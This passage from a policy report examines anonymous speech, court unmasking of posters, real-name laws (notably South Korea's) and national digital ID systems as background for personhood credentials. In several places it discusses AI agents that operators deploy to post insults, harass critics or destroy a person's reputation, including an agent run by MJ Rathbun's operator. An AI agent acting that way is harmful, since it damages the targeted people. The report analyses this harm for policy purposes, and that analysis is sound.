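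| Device holder | Her secret *s*, if the phone can release it, and her agent's instructions, tokens and logs | The same |
| Escrow trustees | Nothing, because there are none | Partial decryptions that together reveal the handle, but no name |

The platform's cell varies most in practice. In 2020 Twitter answered an ICE subpoena with an account's email address, phone number, IP address information and other details, and Google supplied a month of call logs for two phone numbers, according to Just Futures Law, a group that represents immigrants. A forum that accepts a credential instead of an email address and deletes its connection logs after a week would have very little to disclose. That is probably the largest protection an untraceable credential offers against legal demands, and it depends on the forum actually collecting less.

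An issuer such as World, which takes no name at enrolment, could not identify the holder by name even if it could trace a pseudonym back to an enrolment record. It could supply only any contact or payment details it held.

Trustees would receive administrative subpoenas too. If they behaved like T-Mobile, enough of them might comply within a day to meet the threshold for revealing a name. Any process for revealing a holder's name must include a binding rule that trustees act only on a judge's order and after notice to the holder. It must also include money to pay lawyers when an agency insists on disclosure.

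### Can a court make the holder reveal the secret?

A court cannot order 7f3a to do anything without knowing who she is. The secret *s* becomes useful once a claimant or the police suspect Lena, because they can use it to check whether the account is hers.

In American criminal cases, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. Courts disagree about whether typing in a passcode counts as testimony. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to compel it in 2019. New Jersey's allowed it in 2020, reasoning that the state already knew the passcodes existed and that the defendant had them. Federal appeals courts also disagree about fingerprints. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that police could use a suspect's thumb to unlock his phone, while the D.C. Circuit held in 2025 that forcing a suspect to unlock his phone with a thumbprint had violated his rights. The same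 arguments would presumably apply to a phone that holds a credential.

Civil defendants have less protection. Bell's lawyers could ask Lena under oath whether the account is hers, and if she refused to answer because she might incriminate herself, a civil court could often hold her silence against her. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand an encryption key, usually with a judge's permission. Someone who refuses can be imprisoned for two years, or five in cases involving national security or child sexual abuse.

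A judge should rarely need *s* itself, and disclosing it would expose Lena's accounts everywhere. Her phone could instead calculate her pseudonym for the forum alone and prove that the result is correct. If that pseudonym isn't 7f3a, she has evidence in her favour without revealing any other account. The evidence is incomplete, because she might hold a second credential from another issuer. Once courts treat such proofs as routine, employers and police officers may also start asking for them informally, and an innocent person who refuses will look guilty.

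### A remedy against a reputation

The case for disclosure is in one respect stronger in the United States than elsewhere, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If Bell cannot identify the poster, he usually has nobody to sue. He may also be unable to force the platform to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the review site Yelp from an order to delete defamatory reviews.

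Steele suggested that victims can reply on the same site, to the same readers. Shambaugh replied effectively on his own blog, though some commenters still sided with the agent. The suggestion is weaker in one respect than it was in 2005, when the critic also had to type each response. An agent can answer every reply within seconds for as long as its operator pays for it.

A speaker's loss is harder to reverse. Bell can win damages later if a court delays the name, but no court can make people forget who Lena is. Let *p* be the chance that the post is unlawful, *B* the value of the remedy to a genuine victim, and *H* the harm of exposing someone who did nothing unlawful. Disclosure does more good than harm on average when

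*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If exposure would hurt an innocent speaker about as much as a remedy would help a real victim, the claim needs to be more likely good than bad. If exposure would hurt nine times as much, as it might for an employee reporting fraud, the chance that the claim is good has to be above 90%. Judges don't calculate this way, but the formula shows what Delaware gave up when it dropped the balancing step. Under a fixed evidence test, Bell has to prove the same amount whether the poster is a bored reviewer or a whistleblower. Steele's reply, that a further step "needlessly complicates the analysis", is somewhat persuasive in ordinary cases, but much less so where the claimant is an employer or a government that can punish the speaker outside court.

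Judges can also reduce *H* by restricting the name to the claimant's lawyers, or by letting the defendant contest the case anonymously through a lawyer. The victim may not need a name if a platform quickly removes a plainly false post or a deposit pays a small claim, but none of these measures would satisfy someone whose career an agent has ruined.

### Orders that lead nowhere

Some traces end at a record-holder the court cannot reach. If the forum and the access provider are both American, one court can usually order both to disclose their records. If the IP address belongs to a provider in a country that ignores American subpoenas, the claimant has to ask that country's courts for help, and the provider may delete its logs before they act. An operator who rents a server abroad, pays for it in cryptocurrency and connects through a relay creates three such obstacles.

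When an agent's model runs on its operator's own computer, a court loses another possible source of information about who the operator is. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies, each of which might have held account and payment records. A court could have learned something from those companies if anyone had known which ones to ask. An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home leaves no such records. If the agent also publishes on a website that the operator hosts, no independent platform holds records either, and the claimant can seek them only from the hosting company or the domain registrar.

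Arbel and colleagues compare tying agents to people with the rules that make banks identify their customers. The bank rules work because people need banks to move money. Tying agents to people stops working when an agent, such as one that only writes insults, can operate without any institution that checks identity. A court can still order platforms within its jurisdiction to hand over their records, which will sometimes reveal an operator's mistake, such as logging in once from home. If the operator is careful and in another country, the order will produce a pseudonym, an address in a data centre and perhaps the name of a person who sold a credential for $30.

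## What real-name rules did to online behaviour

A government can make posters quicker to identify by requiring websites to collect their names before they post. South Korea required this of large websites from 2007 to 2012, so researchers could compare the same forums before and after the rule.

### South Korea's identity checks

*Real Names and Responsible Speech* dates South Korea's first real-name rule to a 2004 amendment that made people verify their identity before posting on election-related websites. Pressure for a wider law grew after 2005, when internet users identified and hounded a woman who had refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A series of celebrity suicides, which many people blamed on malicious comments, led both main parties to support such a law, as Lee (2012) recalls in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

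The wider law took effect on 27 July 2007. According to 설비건설, a Korean trade magazine, it covered 1,150 public bodies and 35 private operators. The private operators were 16 portals and five sites for user-made content, each with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and 14 news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose to 153 that year, according to *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc*, the Constitutional Court of Korea's later ruling on the law.

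Before posting, a user typically entered their name and resident registration number, the identity number that the state gives each citizen. A credit-rating agency checked that the two matched. The user could then post under a nickname, which hid their name from other readers. The site had to keep the verification data until six months after the post was removed, or indefinitely if the post stayed up. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, about $30,000 at the time.

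The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, did not count blogs, members-only sites or social networks as bulletin boards. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, as Freedom House noted in *Freedom on the Net 2012*. YouTube was not exempt, and rather than check users' names, it switched off uploads in 2009 for those who had set their country to Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). Users could get around this by choosing another country.

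### Measuring the change in abuse

The most quoted figure is the regulator's finding, reported by Poynter (2012), that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Korean press reports put malicious comments at 13.9% of all comments in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008, a fall of 0.9 percentage points, or about one malicious comment in 15. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed between those years.

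For *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), Cho and Kim collected posts from two political forums. One belonged to a large portal and showed nicknames, and the other belonged to a newspaper and had always shown real names. They used software to count posts containing any of 34 swear words. To allow for ordinary seasonal changes, they made the same comparison around the end of July 2006, when there was no real-name law.

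| Forum | Period on each side of the date | Posts with swear words, before and after the law (2007) | Same months a year earlier (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 60 days | 5.2% → 3.7% | 6.0% → 6.7% |
| Nicknames | 6 months | 5.6% → 3.3% | 5.6% → 7.2% |
| Real names | 60 days | 4.7% → 4.7% | 6.9% → 5.2% |
| Real names | 6 months | 5.2% → 5.0% | 6.3% → 5.9% |

(For the first six-month period of 2006 on the nickname forum, the paper's printed total duplicates a 2007 figure. The 5.6% here comes from adding up its user groups.)

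The calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the year without the law from the change in the year with it. For the nickname forum over 60 days, it gives

(3.71 − 5.16) − (6.68 − 5.95) = −2.18 percentage points.

That would be a substantial effect, more than a third of the swearing the forum would otherwise have had. But it assumes that 2007 would have followed the pattern of 2006, and the newspaper forum gives reason to doubt this. The law should have changed little there, because everyone already posted under their real name. Yet the same calculation gives a rise of 1.76 points, nearly as large as the supposed benefit on the other forum. Swearing on these forums evidently varied a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to the law. The six-month figures are also harder to interpret because that period included the presidential election of December 2007,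 which drew in many new people.

It is also unclear what the law changed for most users. Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, and that existing members had to do nothing further. If the law did reduce swearing, it may have done so because the publicity reminded people that the police could find them.

Cho and Kim also followed individuals. Of 199 nickname users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% of the equivalent group in 2006, so the average offender apparently did not reform. According to the abstract, swearing fell mainly among frequent posters, but the paper's individual-level regression suggests the opposite, with a large improvement among people who posted once a month and none among the heaviest users. That regression compares each group of 2007 users with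 all the 2006 users together. People who rarely post are unlikely to swear again in any year because they are unlikely to post again, so the apparent improvement among light users is probably an artefact of this comparison.

### Effects on participation

In the three weeks after the law took effect, daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388, while the number of people posting each day barely changed. Posts had not fallen like this in 2006. Posts on the newspaper forum rose. In a Korean study of internet bulletin boards, Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found fewer posts, comments and participants after the law, and more deletions. Cho and Kim point out that this study covered only ten days on either side of the change.

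A brief chilling effect therefore seems likely, but neither study can establish how long it lasted. Monthly posts on the nickname forum rose from about 18,000 to 44,000 over six months, but interest in the election could easily have hidden a continuing loss of more cautious users.

### Verified sites with more abuse

By the general election of April 2012, the government had announced that it would repeal the law, and some news sites had stopped checking names. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two-week campaign. On the five sites that still verified identities, 18.1% of comments contained abusive words, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

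Cho and Kwon treated each site's choice of whether to verify as random, which is hard to accept. Heavy commenters, who wrote ten or more comments in the fortnight, supplied 48% of comments on the verifying sites but only 21% on the others. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching people who wrote similar numbers and lengths of comments, and the verifying sites still did worse. But this matching cannot correct for readers' politics or how strictly each site was moderated. The result is therefore good evidence that verification did not keep a site civil, but weak evidence that it caused abuse.

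Commenters could also log in through a social network, which displayed their profile beside their comments. Of the comments posted this way, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of all others. Cho and Kwon suggest that people care more about being visible to their peers than about being traceable by the state. Self-selection could also explain the difference, because people chose how to log in, and someone planning to insult a candidate had good reason not to attach their Facebook profile. A few prolific users also affected the totals. One person without a linked profile wrote 48 comments, 32 of them abusive, and one with a linked profile wrote 119, none of them abusive.

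### The SK Communications breach

In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the South Korean portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The country had about 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers, email addresses and encrypted resident registration numbers, which people could not change at the time.

The identity law was only partly to blame for the breach. Korean companies had collected registration numbers for years before the law and would probably have held many of them without it. But the law required large sites to keep verification data, sometimes for as long as a post existed, which made it harder for them to limit what a thief could take. In December 2011, five months after the breach, the regulator announced that it would phase the law out.

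### Why the court struck the law down

The Constitutional Court acted first, on 23 August 2012, when its eight judges unanimously struck down the rule for private websites. An online newspaper, Media Today, had brought the case, along with three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. The regulator argued that the law did not restrict anonymous speech, because users could still post under nicknames. The judges disagreed because, in their view, the constitution protects a speaker's right not to reveal their identity to anyone, including the website.

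The court applied a proportionality test. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks might help, but found that less intrusive measures were available. Police could often trace an offender through an IP address, and websites could remove or temporarily block unlawful posts. Identity checks also failed when someone used another person's name and number.

The judges weighed the law's benefits against its harms. The regulator's own research had not shown a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Users could move to foreign websites or exempt social networks, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage. People without a registration number, including foreigners and many Koreans abroad, could not post at all. Keeping everyone's details increased the risk of leaks and of officials using the data for other purposes. The court concluded that the law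 "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

South Korea kept some identity checks after the ruling. In *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021), the Constitutional Court of Korea also rejected the separate rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns. But in December 2022 it voted five to four to keep checks on message boards run by public bodies, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The idea of a wider real-name rule had returned in 2019 after another celebrity's death. In a debate published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the law professor Jeong Wan argued that asking for a name is not a punishment and so cannot be a harsh policy. Sohn Ji-won, a lawyer at Open Net, replied that the policy sacrifices the freedom of the law-abiding majority.

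### Lasting pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, tried both pseudonyms and real names within two years. Until December 2013, readers could comment under any username and easily create another if moderators blocked them. The site then required commenters to verify their accounts through Facebook but still let them use a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved to Facebook's own commenting system, which displayed each person's Facebook name and picture.

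Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, distinguish three properties that people tend to lump together as "anonymity". An identity is durable if it is hard to replace, connected if readers can link a comment to the rest of the writer's life, and traceable if someone, such as the platform or the police, can find the real person. The first change at the Huffington Post made identities more durable, and the second made them more connected.

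The researchers collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles from January 2013 to early 2015. That was too many to judge by hand, so they used software to score each comment's "cognitive complexity". The score rises with long words, causal words such as "because" and tentative words such as "perhaps", and falls with negations and expressions of certainty. Earlier work had found that the score tracks how well speakers justify their positions, but it does not measure whether a comment is polite or correct.

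Scores were highest in the middle phase, but the number of commenters fell steeply, so the scores could have risen simply because trolls left. Moore and colleagues therefore looked at 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, and found that their scores rose by 0.24 points. This is a modest shift, because the score adds or subtracts ten standardised word measures, which would give single comments a standard deviation of about 3.2 points if the measures were independent. The researchers compare the shift with a gap of 0.32 points between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament.

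The second change lowered the scores again. For this change, the researchers could follow only 8,805 people, who had already been using their Facebook picture on the site. These people had less anonymity to lose than most, so losing it is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Moore and colleagues suspect that the audience mattered more. Friends and relatives could now see the comments, and people may argue less carefully among friends than with strangers who disagree.

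Swearing followed a similar pattern. According to a summary in The Conversation, an earlier analysis by Fredheim, Moore and Naughton found that offensive language dropped significantly after the first change, even among people who stayed. *Talking Politics Online* (Fredheim and Moore, 2015) reported that people gave reasons more often under pseudonyms than in either other phase. *The Impact of Commenting Systems on Civility*, Bruns's (2016) notes on a conference talk, recorded that incivility rose again under real names. Insults aimed at women had fallen by more than average in the pseudonymous phase.

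These studies share a data source and several authors, so they do not independently confirm one another. The three phases also ran one after another, and no part of the site was left unchanged for comparison. Moderators worked throughout, and Moore and colleagues do not know whether moderation policies changed. If moderators were stricter in early 2014, that may explain some of the improvement.

### Angry people who sign their names

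Some abusive people want others to know who they are. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition between 2010 and 2013. They used software to search the comments for 1,481 insults, swear words and expressions of disgust. Commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than those who hid them.

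The researchers explain this by treating the abuse as an attempt to enforce social norms. Someone who believes a politician is corrupt may feel righteous about saying so rudely, and signing their real name makes the accusation more credible. The theory fits petitions well, because people sign them to be counted on one side of a dispute, but it fits the harassment of a private person less well.

The "anonymous" commenters had given openPetition a real name and address but chose to hide the name from other readers. The study therefore compares visible names with hidden ones, and does not test what happens when nobody can trace the writer. Commenters also chose whether to show their names, and more cautious people may both hide their names and swear less. If so, making them show their names would not make them ruder.

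MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* goes further and argues that forcing people to use real names could worsen discrimination and harassment. A visible name can reveal a person's sex, ethnicity or religion to someone looking for a target. The Korean figures are not evidence either way, because the law there left names hidden from readers.

### Registration on Chinese platforms

Beijing's city government ordered microblogs, including Sina Weibo, to register users' real identities by March 2012. Sina Weibo had around 300 million users at the time and found the checks very hard to carry out, according to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*. *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) studied posts from before and after the rule and concluded that it might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. Because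 enforcement was patchy, any such effect probably came as much from the announcement as from the checks.

A national cybersecurity law extended real-name registration in June 2017. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* uses this as a natural experiment, comparing two platforms for investors that introduced real-name checks at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that had adopted the checks, relative to the one that had not yet adopted them. This is a stronger design than a comparison with the previous year, because stock market news reached both platforms at once.

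Li and Hui's results in *The Impact of Anonymity*, which covers 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums, are less encouraging. Piracy fell only very briefly after the 2017 rule, then rose above its earlier level. The rule would have looked successful in a study that stopped after a few weeks, so the 60-day results from Korea should be read with caution. The two Chinese findings can both be true, since an investor spreading false rumours has a lot to lose if the authorities investigate, while a forum user sharing a film may soon notice that nobody is pursuing them.

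### Facebook's name policy

Companies have made similar rules even where no law required them. Facebook requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life, and can demand documents from anyone whose name it doubts. It once locked out a man who shared the name of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. It also locked out Native American users whose surnames its staff thought were invented.

In September 2014 a single user reported several hundred drag performers' accounts as fake, and Facebook suspended many of them. Its product chief, Chris Cox, apologised the next month. Since December 2015, people who report a name have had to give more detail, and users have been able to explain special circumstances, such as hiding from a stalker. Facebook kept its real-name rule. Google abandoned a similar one on its social network, Google+, in July 2014.

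The drag performers' case shows how a harasser can use a name rule against the people it was meant to protect. Reporting someone takes almost no effort, while the person reported has to produce identity documents or lose their account. A service that checks personhood instead of names would remove this means of harassment, because it would have no reason to police its members' names.

### New proposals since 2025

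Governments are still adopting and proposing identity rules for social networks. Under a Vietnamese decree in force since late December 2024, only people who have verified their accounts with a local phone number or an identity number may post or comment on social networks. At Davos in January 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed that platforms link every account to a European digital identity wallet. Users could keep their nicknames, but the authorities could identify anyone who committed a crime.

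Sánchez's plan closely resembles the Korean law, as both hide people's names but give the state access to them. A wallet could avoid one of the law's worst features, because websites would not need to store identity numbers. Somebody would still have to hold the link between each nickname and the person behind it, and the Korean results give little reason to expect that the plan would reduce abuse much or for long.

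### How far the results apply to personhood credentials

A personhood credential gives a forum user a durable pseudonym that isn't connected to their accounts elsewhere. The closest precedent is the Huffington Post's middle phase, which is encouraging for people who want civil discussion without names. But commenters in that phase knew their accounts were linked to Facebook, where many people used their real names. They may have behaved better because they had a reputation to protect on the site, or because they thought someone could find them. An unlinkable credential would preserve the first motive and mostly remove the second, but none of these studies tested such a credential.

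The Korean law made people traceable but did not limit how many accounts one person could hold, and without such a limit a site cannot keep a banned user out. The law's disappointing results are therefore evidence against checking names, but they provide little evidence about whether limiting accounts per person would work.

All the studies also concern people who typed their own comments, before capable AI agents existed. If identity rules restrain abuse, they probably do so largely by making people hesitate before they post. An operator who never reads an agent's posts doesn't have that moment of hesitation. A ban, by contrast, removes the agent whether or not anyone feels ashamed. The old measures of abuse would also need replacing, because a language model can ruin someone's reputation without swearing, and it can fill the attack with words like "because" and "perhaps", which would earn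 a high score for cognitive complexity.

A forum could find out which motive matters by randomly giving new members lasting pseudonyms that either nobody can trace or a court can have unmasked. Both groups would have a reputation to lose and face the same bans, so a difference in their behaviour would be good evidence of the effect of traceability alone. The forum would also have to record which posts came from agents, because traceability might affect people who write for themselves but not people who leave the writing to software.

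## What national electronic ID shows about exclusion and expanding use

Everyone in such an experiment would already have managed to get a credential. The best evidence about people who cannot get one comes from national ID systems, which have enrolled whole populations. Governments have required these IDs for getting food, phones and bank accounts. The systems mostly identify people by name, so they are not personhood credentials. But a credential based on government documents would rely on the same registries and offices and leave out many of the same people.

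### Three ways to be shut out

Some people cannot enrol because they have no birth certificate, live too far from an office, or have fingers or eyes that a scanner cannot read. Others enrol but later fail an identity check because the scanner doesn't recognise them or the network is down. Others lose the card or phone that holds their credential and cannot recover it. These problems need different remedies, and a high enrolment figure suggests only that the first is uncommon.

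According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. Over half are children whose births were never registered, which leaves roughly 400 million adults. In Sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have ID, and in nine countries fewer than 70% do. Many more people have a document they cannot use online, and 2.9 billion lack access to a digital ID for online transactions. In the surveyed countries that offer a digital ID, about 32% of adults said they had one and 23% had used it.

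About 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card. Supporters of national ID treat this as a reason to enrol everyone quickly. Critics can cite the same figure, because the obstacle is usually a rule that requires ID to buy one.

Failures on the day of a check are harder to interpret, because an average rate doesn't show who fails. If 2% of monthly checks fail, everyone might fail about once every four years, which is a nuisance, or the same one person in fifty might fail every month and be cut off completely.

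A state that knows who someone is can usually replace a lost card, but access to a private wallet is harder to restore. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) describes serious recovery problems when only the user holds the keys, and notes that the workarounds often reduce the user's control. BrightID users who never set up recovery contacts have complained that they had to start again with a new account.

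### Fingerprints at Jharkhand's ration shops

In 2009, when a third of the country had no birth certificate, India set up the authority that runs Aadhaar. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) reports that the authority had generated over 1.38 billion numbers by July 2024, equal to more than 96% of the population. Some holders have since died, so the share of living people with a number is somewhat lower.

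*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) is the strongest study of what happens when a benefit depends on Aadhaar. It examines ration shops in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where dealers sell subsidised grain on the government's behalf and some keep part of it. The economists measured "leakage", the gap between the grain the state sends to dealers and the grain households receive.

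The state introduced fingerprint checks in 87 randomly chosen blocks, or sub-districts, out of 132. Before a dealer there handed over grain, a member of the household had to put a finger on a reader, which compared the print with the one in Aadhaar's central database. The other 45 blocks did not start until May 2017. Because the choice was random, any difference between the two groups early in 2017 is good evidence of the checks' effect.

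The checks did not reduce leakage, which was about 20% in the blocks without them. They were poorly matched to the theft, because at most 3% of ration cards were fake and a customer whose fingerprint matches can still receive less than her full ration. The checks also made food more trouble to collect. An earlier version of the paper reported that households without a linked Aadhaar number received about 10% less than they otherwise would have.

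These results agree with an earlier survey of 890 households by the economist Jean Drèze and others, who had called the reform "pain without gain". The two teams disagree about the next stage, "reconciliation", which began in July 2017. The state started using the shops' new digital records to decide how much grain to send, and sent none if the records implied that a dealer still had a month's supply. The records showed the average dealer in the 87 blocks holding 7,700 kilograms, but many dealers had already sold some or all of their recorded stock.

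In the first month, about 1.6 million more people than before received nothing, or 13% of beneficiaries in those blocks. Over four months, households bore 49% of the cut, and the other 51% came out of what dealers had stored or would have stolen. Complaints from households and dealers led the state to suspend the policy, and it did not try again until August 2018.

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and other researchers object that the state had only recovered some past thefts, and that most of the improvement disappeared within three months. They also correctly point out that the evidence for a fall in leakage comes from a comparison before and after reconciliation, not from the randomised part of the study. Muralidharan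 and colleagues suggest that reconciliation might have worked if dealers had started with a clean slate, which is plausible, but nobody tested it in 2017.

Biometric checks don't have to exclude this many people. In an earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, the same economists, Muralidharan and colleagues, studied smartcards used to pay pensioners and workers on a public jobs scheme. Leakage from the jobs scheme fell by about 40%, without a measurable loss of access. Officials there kept paying people who had no card, whereas in Jharkhand a household could go without rice if a fingerprint check failed.

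### The government's reply and the 2018 judgment

In March 2018 the head of the Aadhaar authority told India's Supreme Court that about 12% of authentication attempts for government services failed. The authority replied to critics that a failed attempt does not mean a denied benefit, since a person can try another finger and officials must offer an alternative. The 12% figure therefore should not be read as the share of people denied benefits, but the alternative helps only if dealers and officials actually offer it. Drèze found that the checks caused the most trouble for widows, the elderly and manual workers, who are often the least able to insist on an alternative.

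Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached. On 22 September 2017 the state government listed the removal of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. It had given totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Drèze notes that the economists' own data indicate most of the cards belonged to real people, who tended to be poorer and less educated than other cardholders. Six days after the announcement, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old whose family's card had been cancelled, died after prolonged hunger. The state government attributed her death to malaria.

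In September 2018, the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that the government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax returns. It struck down the rules that made people link their bank accounts and phone numbers to Aadhaar, barred private companies from demanding Aadhaar under the existing law, and held that schools could not require it for admission. It also cut the authority's limit for keeping authentication records from five years to six months.

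The majority relied on the government's claim that the biometrics were 99.76% accurate, and reasoned that abolishing Aadhaar would hurt far more people than it would protect. Even if that figure was right, an error rate of 0.24% among 1.2 billion people would affect nearly three million. The state could have protected them with far less disruption than abolition by keeping Aadhaar and requiring shops to serve ration-card holders whose fingerprints failed to match.

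Larkin and DiResta cite a 2019 survey in which 90% of users were somewhat or very satisfied. This is consistent with the findings from Jharkhand, because a system can work well for nine people in ten and still cause some of the others to lose food.

### Nigeria's phone numbers

Nigeria's National Identification Number is compulsory, and people need it to get a passport, open a bank account, register to vote or keep a SIM card. Larkin and DiResta report that the government had issued 118.4 million numbers by March 2025, against a World Bank target of 180 million by the end of 2026. Reaching the target would have required enrolling almost three million people a month for 21 months.

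In April 2022, before everyone had enrolled, the government enforced the rule by ordering phone companies to block outgoing calls from about 73 million SIM cards whose owners had not linked them to an ID number. Many people have several SIM cards, so the order affected fewer than 73 million people, but they included people who had not managed to enrol as well as those who had not bothered.

People still run into trouble after they enrol. Some have corrected their name in the national register, then found that their bank kept the old one. When the system locks elderly people out of their SIM cards, they may have to travel far to an enrolment centre, which is hardest for those in poor health.

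A website that accepted only credentials based on the Nigerian number would repeat all of these exclusions online. Adler and colleagues want several issuers partly for this reason, but a second issuer would help the excluded people only if it did not also require the national number.

### Estonia's logs and its faulty chips

Estonia is the strongest example in favor of national electronic ID. It introduced a compulsory card in 2002. Now 99% of residents have a digital ID, and 70% say they use it regularly. All government services are available online. The government estimates that people made over 800 million digital signatures in the first twenty years, or about 30 per resident per year.

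Much of the trust comes from openness about who looks at the data. Larkin and DiResta describe a "Data tracker" that shows citizens who accessed their personal data, when and for what purpose. An official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity therefore knows that the neighbour may see the search. Larkin and DiResta found no equally transparent system in the other six countries they examined.

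A log records only access that passes through it. In July 2021 a hacker exploited a flaw in a government service to download about 286,000 ID photographs. The log also cannot stop an official from misusing data after a legitimate search, or help someone who never checks it.

In August 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told Estonia that chips in its ID cards generated keys too predictably. Someone who knew a card's public key could calculate the private one, which the researchers estimated would cost tens of thousands of dollars per card, and then sign documents as the card's owner. The flaw affected over 750,000 cards issued since October 2014, as Diehm and Royer recount.

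Estonia first closed its public directory of keys. It then wrote software that let people replace their keys online or at an office, and in November it suspended the certificates of affected cards that had not been updated. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaw. People with Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a SIM card, could carry on as usual, so having a second method protected them better than any assurance about the card's security.

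The repair is impressive, but it was possible because the researchers reported what they found. The repair also moved the cards to elliptic-curve keys, so the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 might force Estonia to replace the keys again.

Diehm and Royer add that Estonians lost €21.5 million to cyber and payment fraud in 2023. This fairly rebuts the official who said in 2014 that there had been no fraud in 12 years. It is weaker evidence against the card, because the total doesn't show how much of the fraud the card made easier.

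### German pseudonyms and Utah's consent rule

When an Estonian logs in with the national ID card, the service receives a certificate containing their name and a personal code. Every service sees the same code, so any two can match their records exactly, which a personhood credential is meant to prevent. The card therefore cannot serve as a personhood credential, though it would be a good basis for issuing one.

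Germany's identity card can do something closer. Besides disclosing a name, its chip can give a service a pseudonym that differs from the one it gives every other service. Suppose the card holds a secret number *s*, and the service has a public point *Q* on an elliptic curve. The chip calculates

pseudonym = hash(*s* · *Q*).

This plays the same role as *F*(*s*, *A*), but *Q* is calculated from a private number *x* as *Q* = *x* · *G*, where *G* is a fixed public point. Since *s* · *Q* equals *x* · (*s* · *G*), anyone who had *x* and the card's public key, *s* · *G*, could calculate the pseudonym without the card. Privacy from the state therefore depends on how the authorities handle *x* and the public key.

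The pseudonym is also tied to the card, not the person, so a banned user can return with a replacement card. This makes the function good for private logins but weaker than a personhood credential at keeping banned users out.

Germany also limits what services can request. Each service must get a certificate, issued by a federal office, that lists the details it may read, and the chip releases nothing else. Utah's new law on state-endorsed digital identity relies more on the holder. DiResta describes it as designed around the user's consent to each disclosure, and notes that the American Civil Liberties Union has praised it. The Utah system is too new to have a track record. Consent protects people well when they can refuse and still get the service. But a landlord or employer who insists on a birth date will usually get it, so limits on what may be requested better protect people with little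 bargaining power.

Since 2018, India's Aadhaar authority has been able to give each organisation a different token in place of a person's number. Because the authority generates the tokens, it can link all of a person's tokens, which the issuer of a personhood credential cannot do.

| System | What a service receives | Can services match a person's records by it? | Can it limit accounts per person? |
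|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar number | The same number as every other service | Yes | Yes |
| Aadhaar token | A token for that organisation | Only with the authority's help | Yes |
| Estonian ID card | Name and personal code | Yes | Yes |
| German card pseudonym | A pseudonym for that card and service | No | Until the holder gets a new card |
| Utah digital identity | Details the holder agrees to disclose | Depends on the details | Depends on the details |
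| Personhood credential | A pseudonym for that service | No, even with the issuer's help | Yes, up to the number of credentials held |

### From one purpose to many

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to keep records for pension payments. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it in any new system for identifying individuals. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, and a 1970 law made banks collect it, as DiResta recounts. Social Security cards carried a warning from 1946 until 1972 that they were not for identification, but the warning had no visible effect.

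Congress tried to stop the spread of the Social Security number in 1974. The Privacy Act made it unlawful for government agencies to deny someone a benefit for refusing to give their number, except where the use was already established or required by federal law. Two years later, Congress let states demand it for taxes, welfare and driving licences. The number could spread without anyone planning a national identifier, because once nearly everyone had one, each agency could use it instead of creating its own, and each new use made it more useful to the next agency.

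Aadhaar followed a similar course much faster. The government presented it as a way to give an identity to people who had none, and it is now necessary for most welfare, banking and healthcare. The 2018 judgment limited private use, but less than a year later, in 2019, Parliament amended the law to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agreed. In February 2025 the government began giving private companies access to Aadhaar's face recognition. The court's limits on compulsion have partly survived, though there is now a proposal to require Aadhaar for voting.

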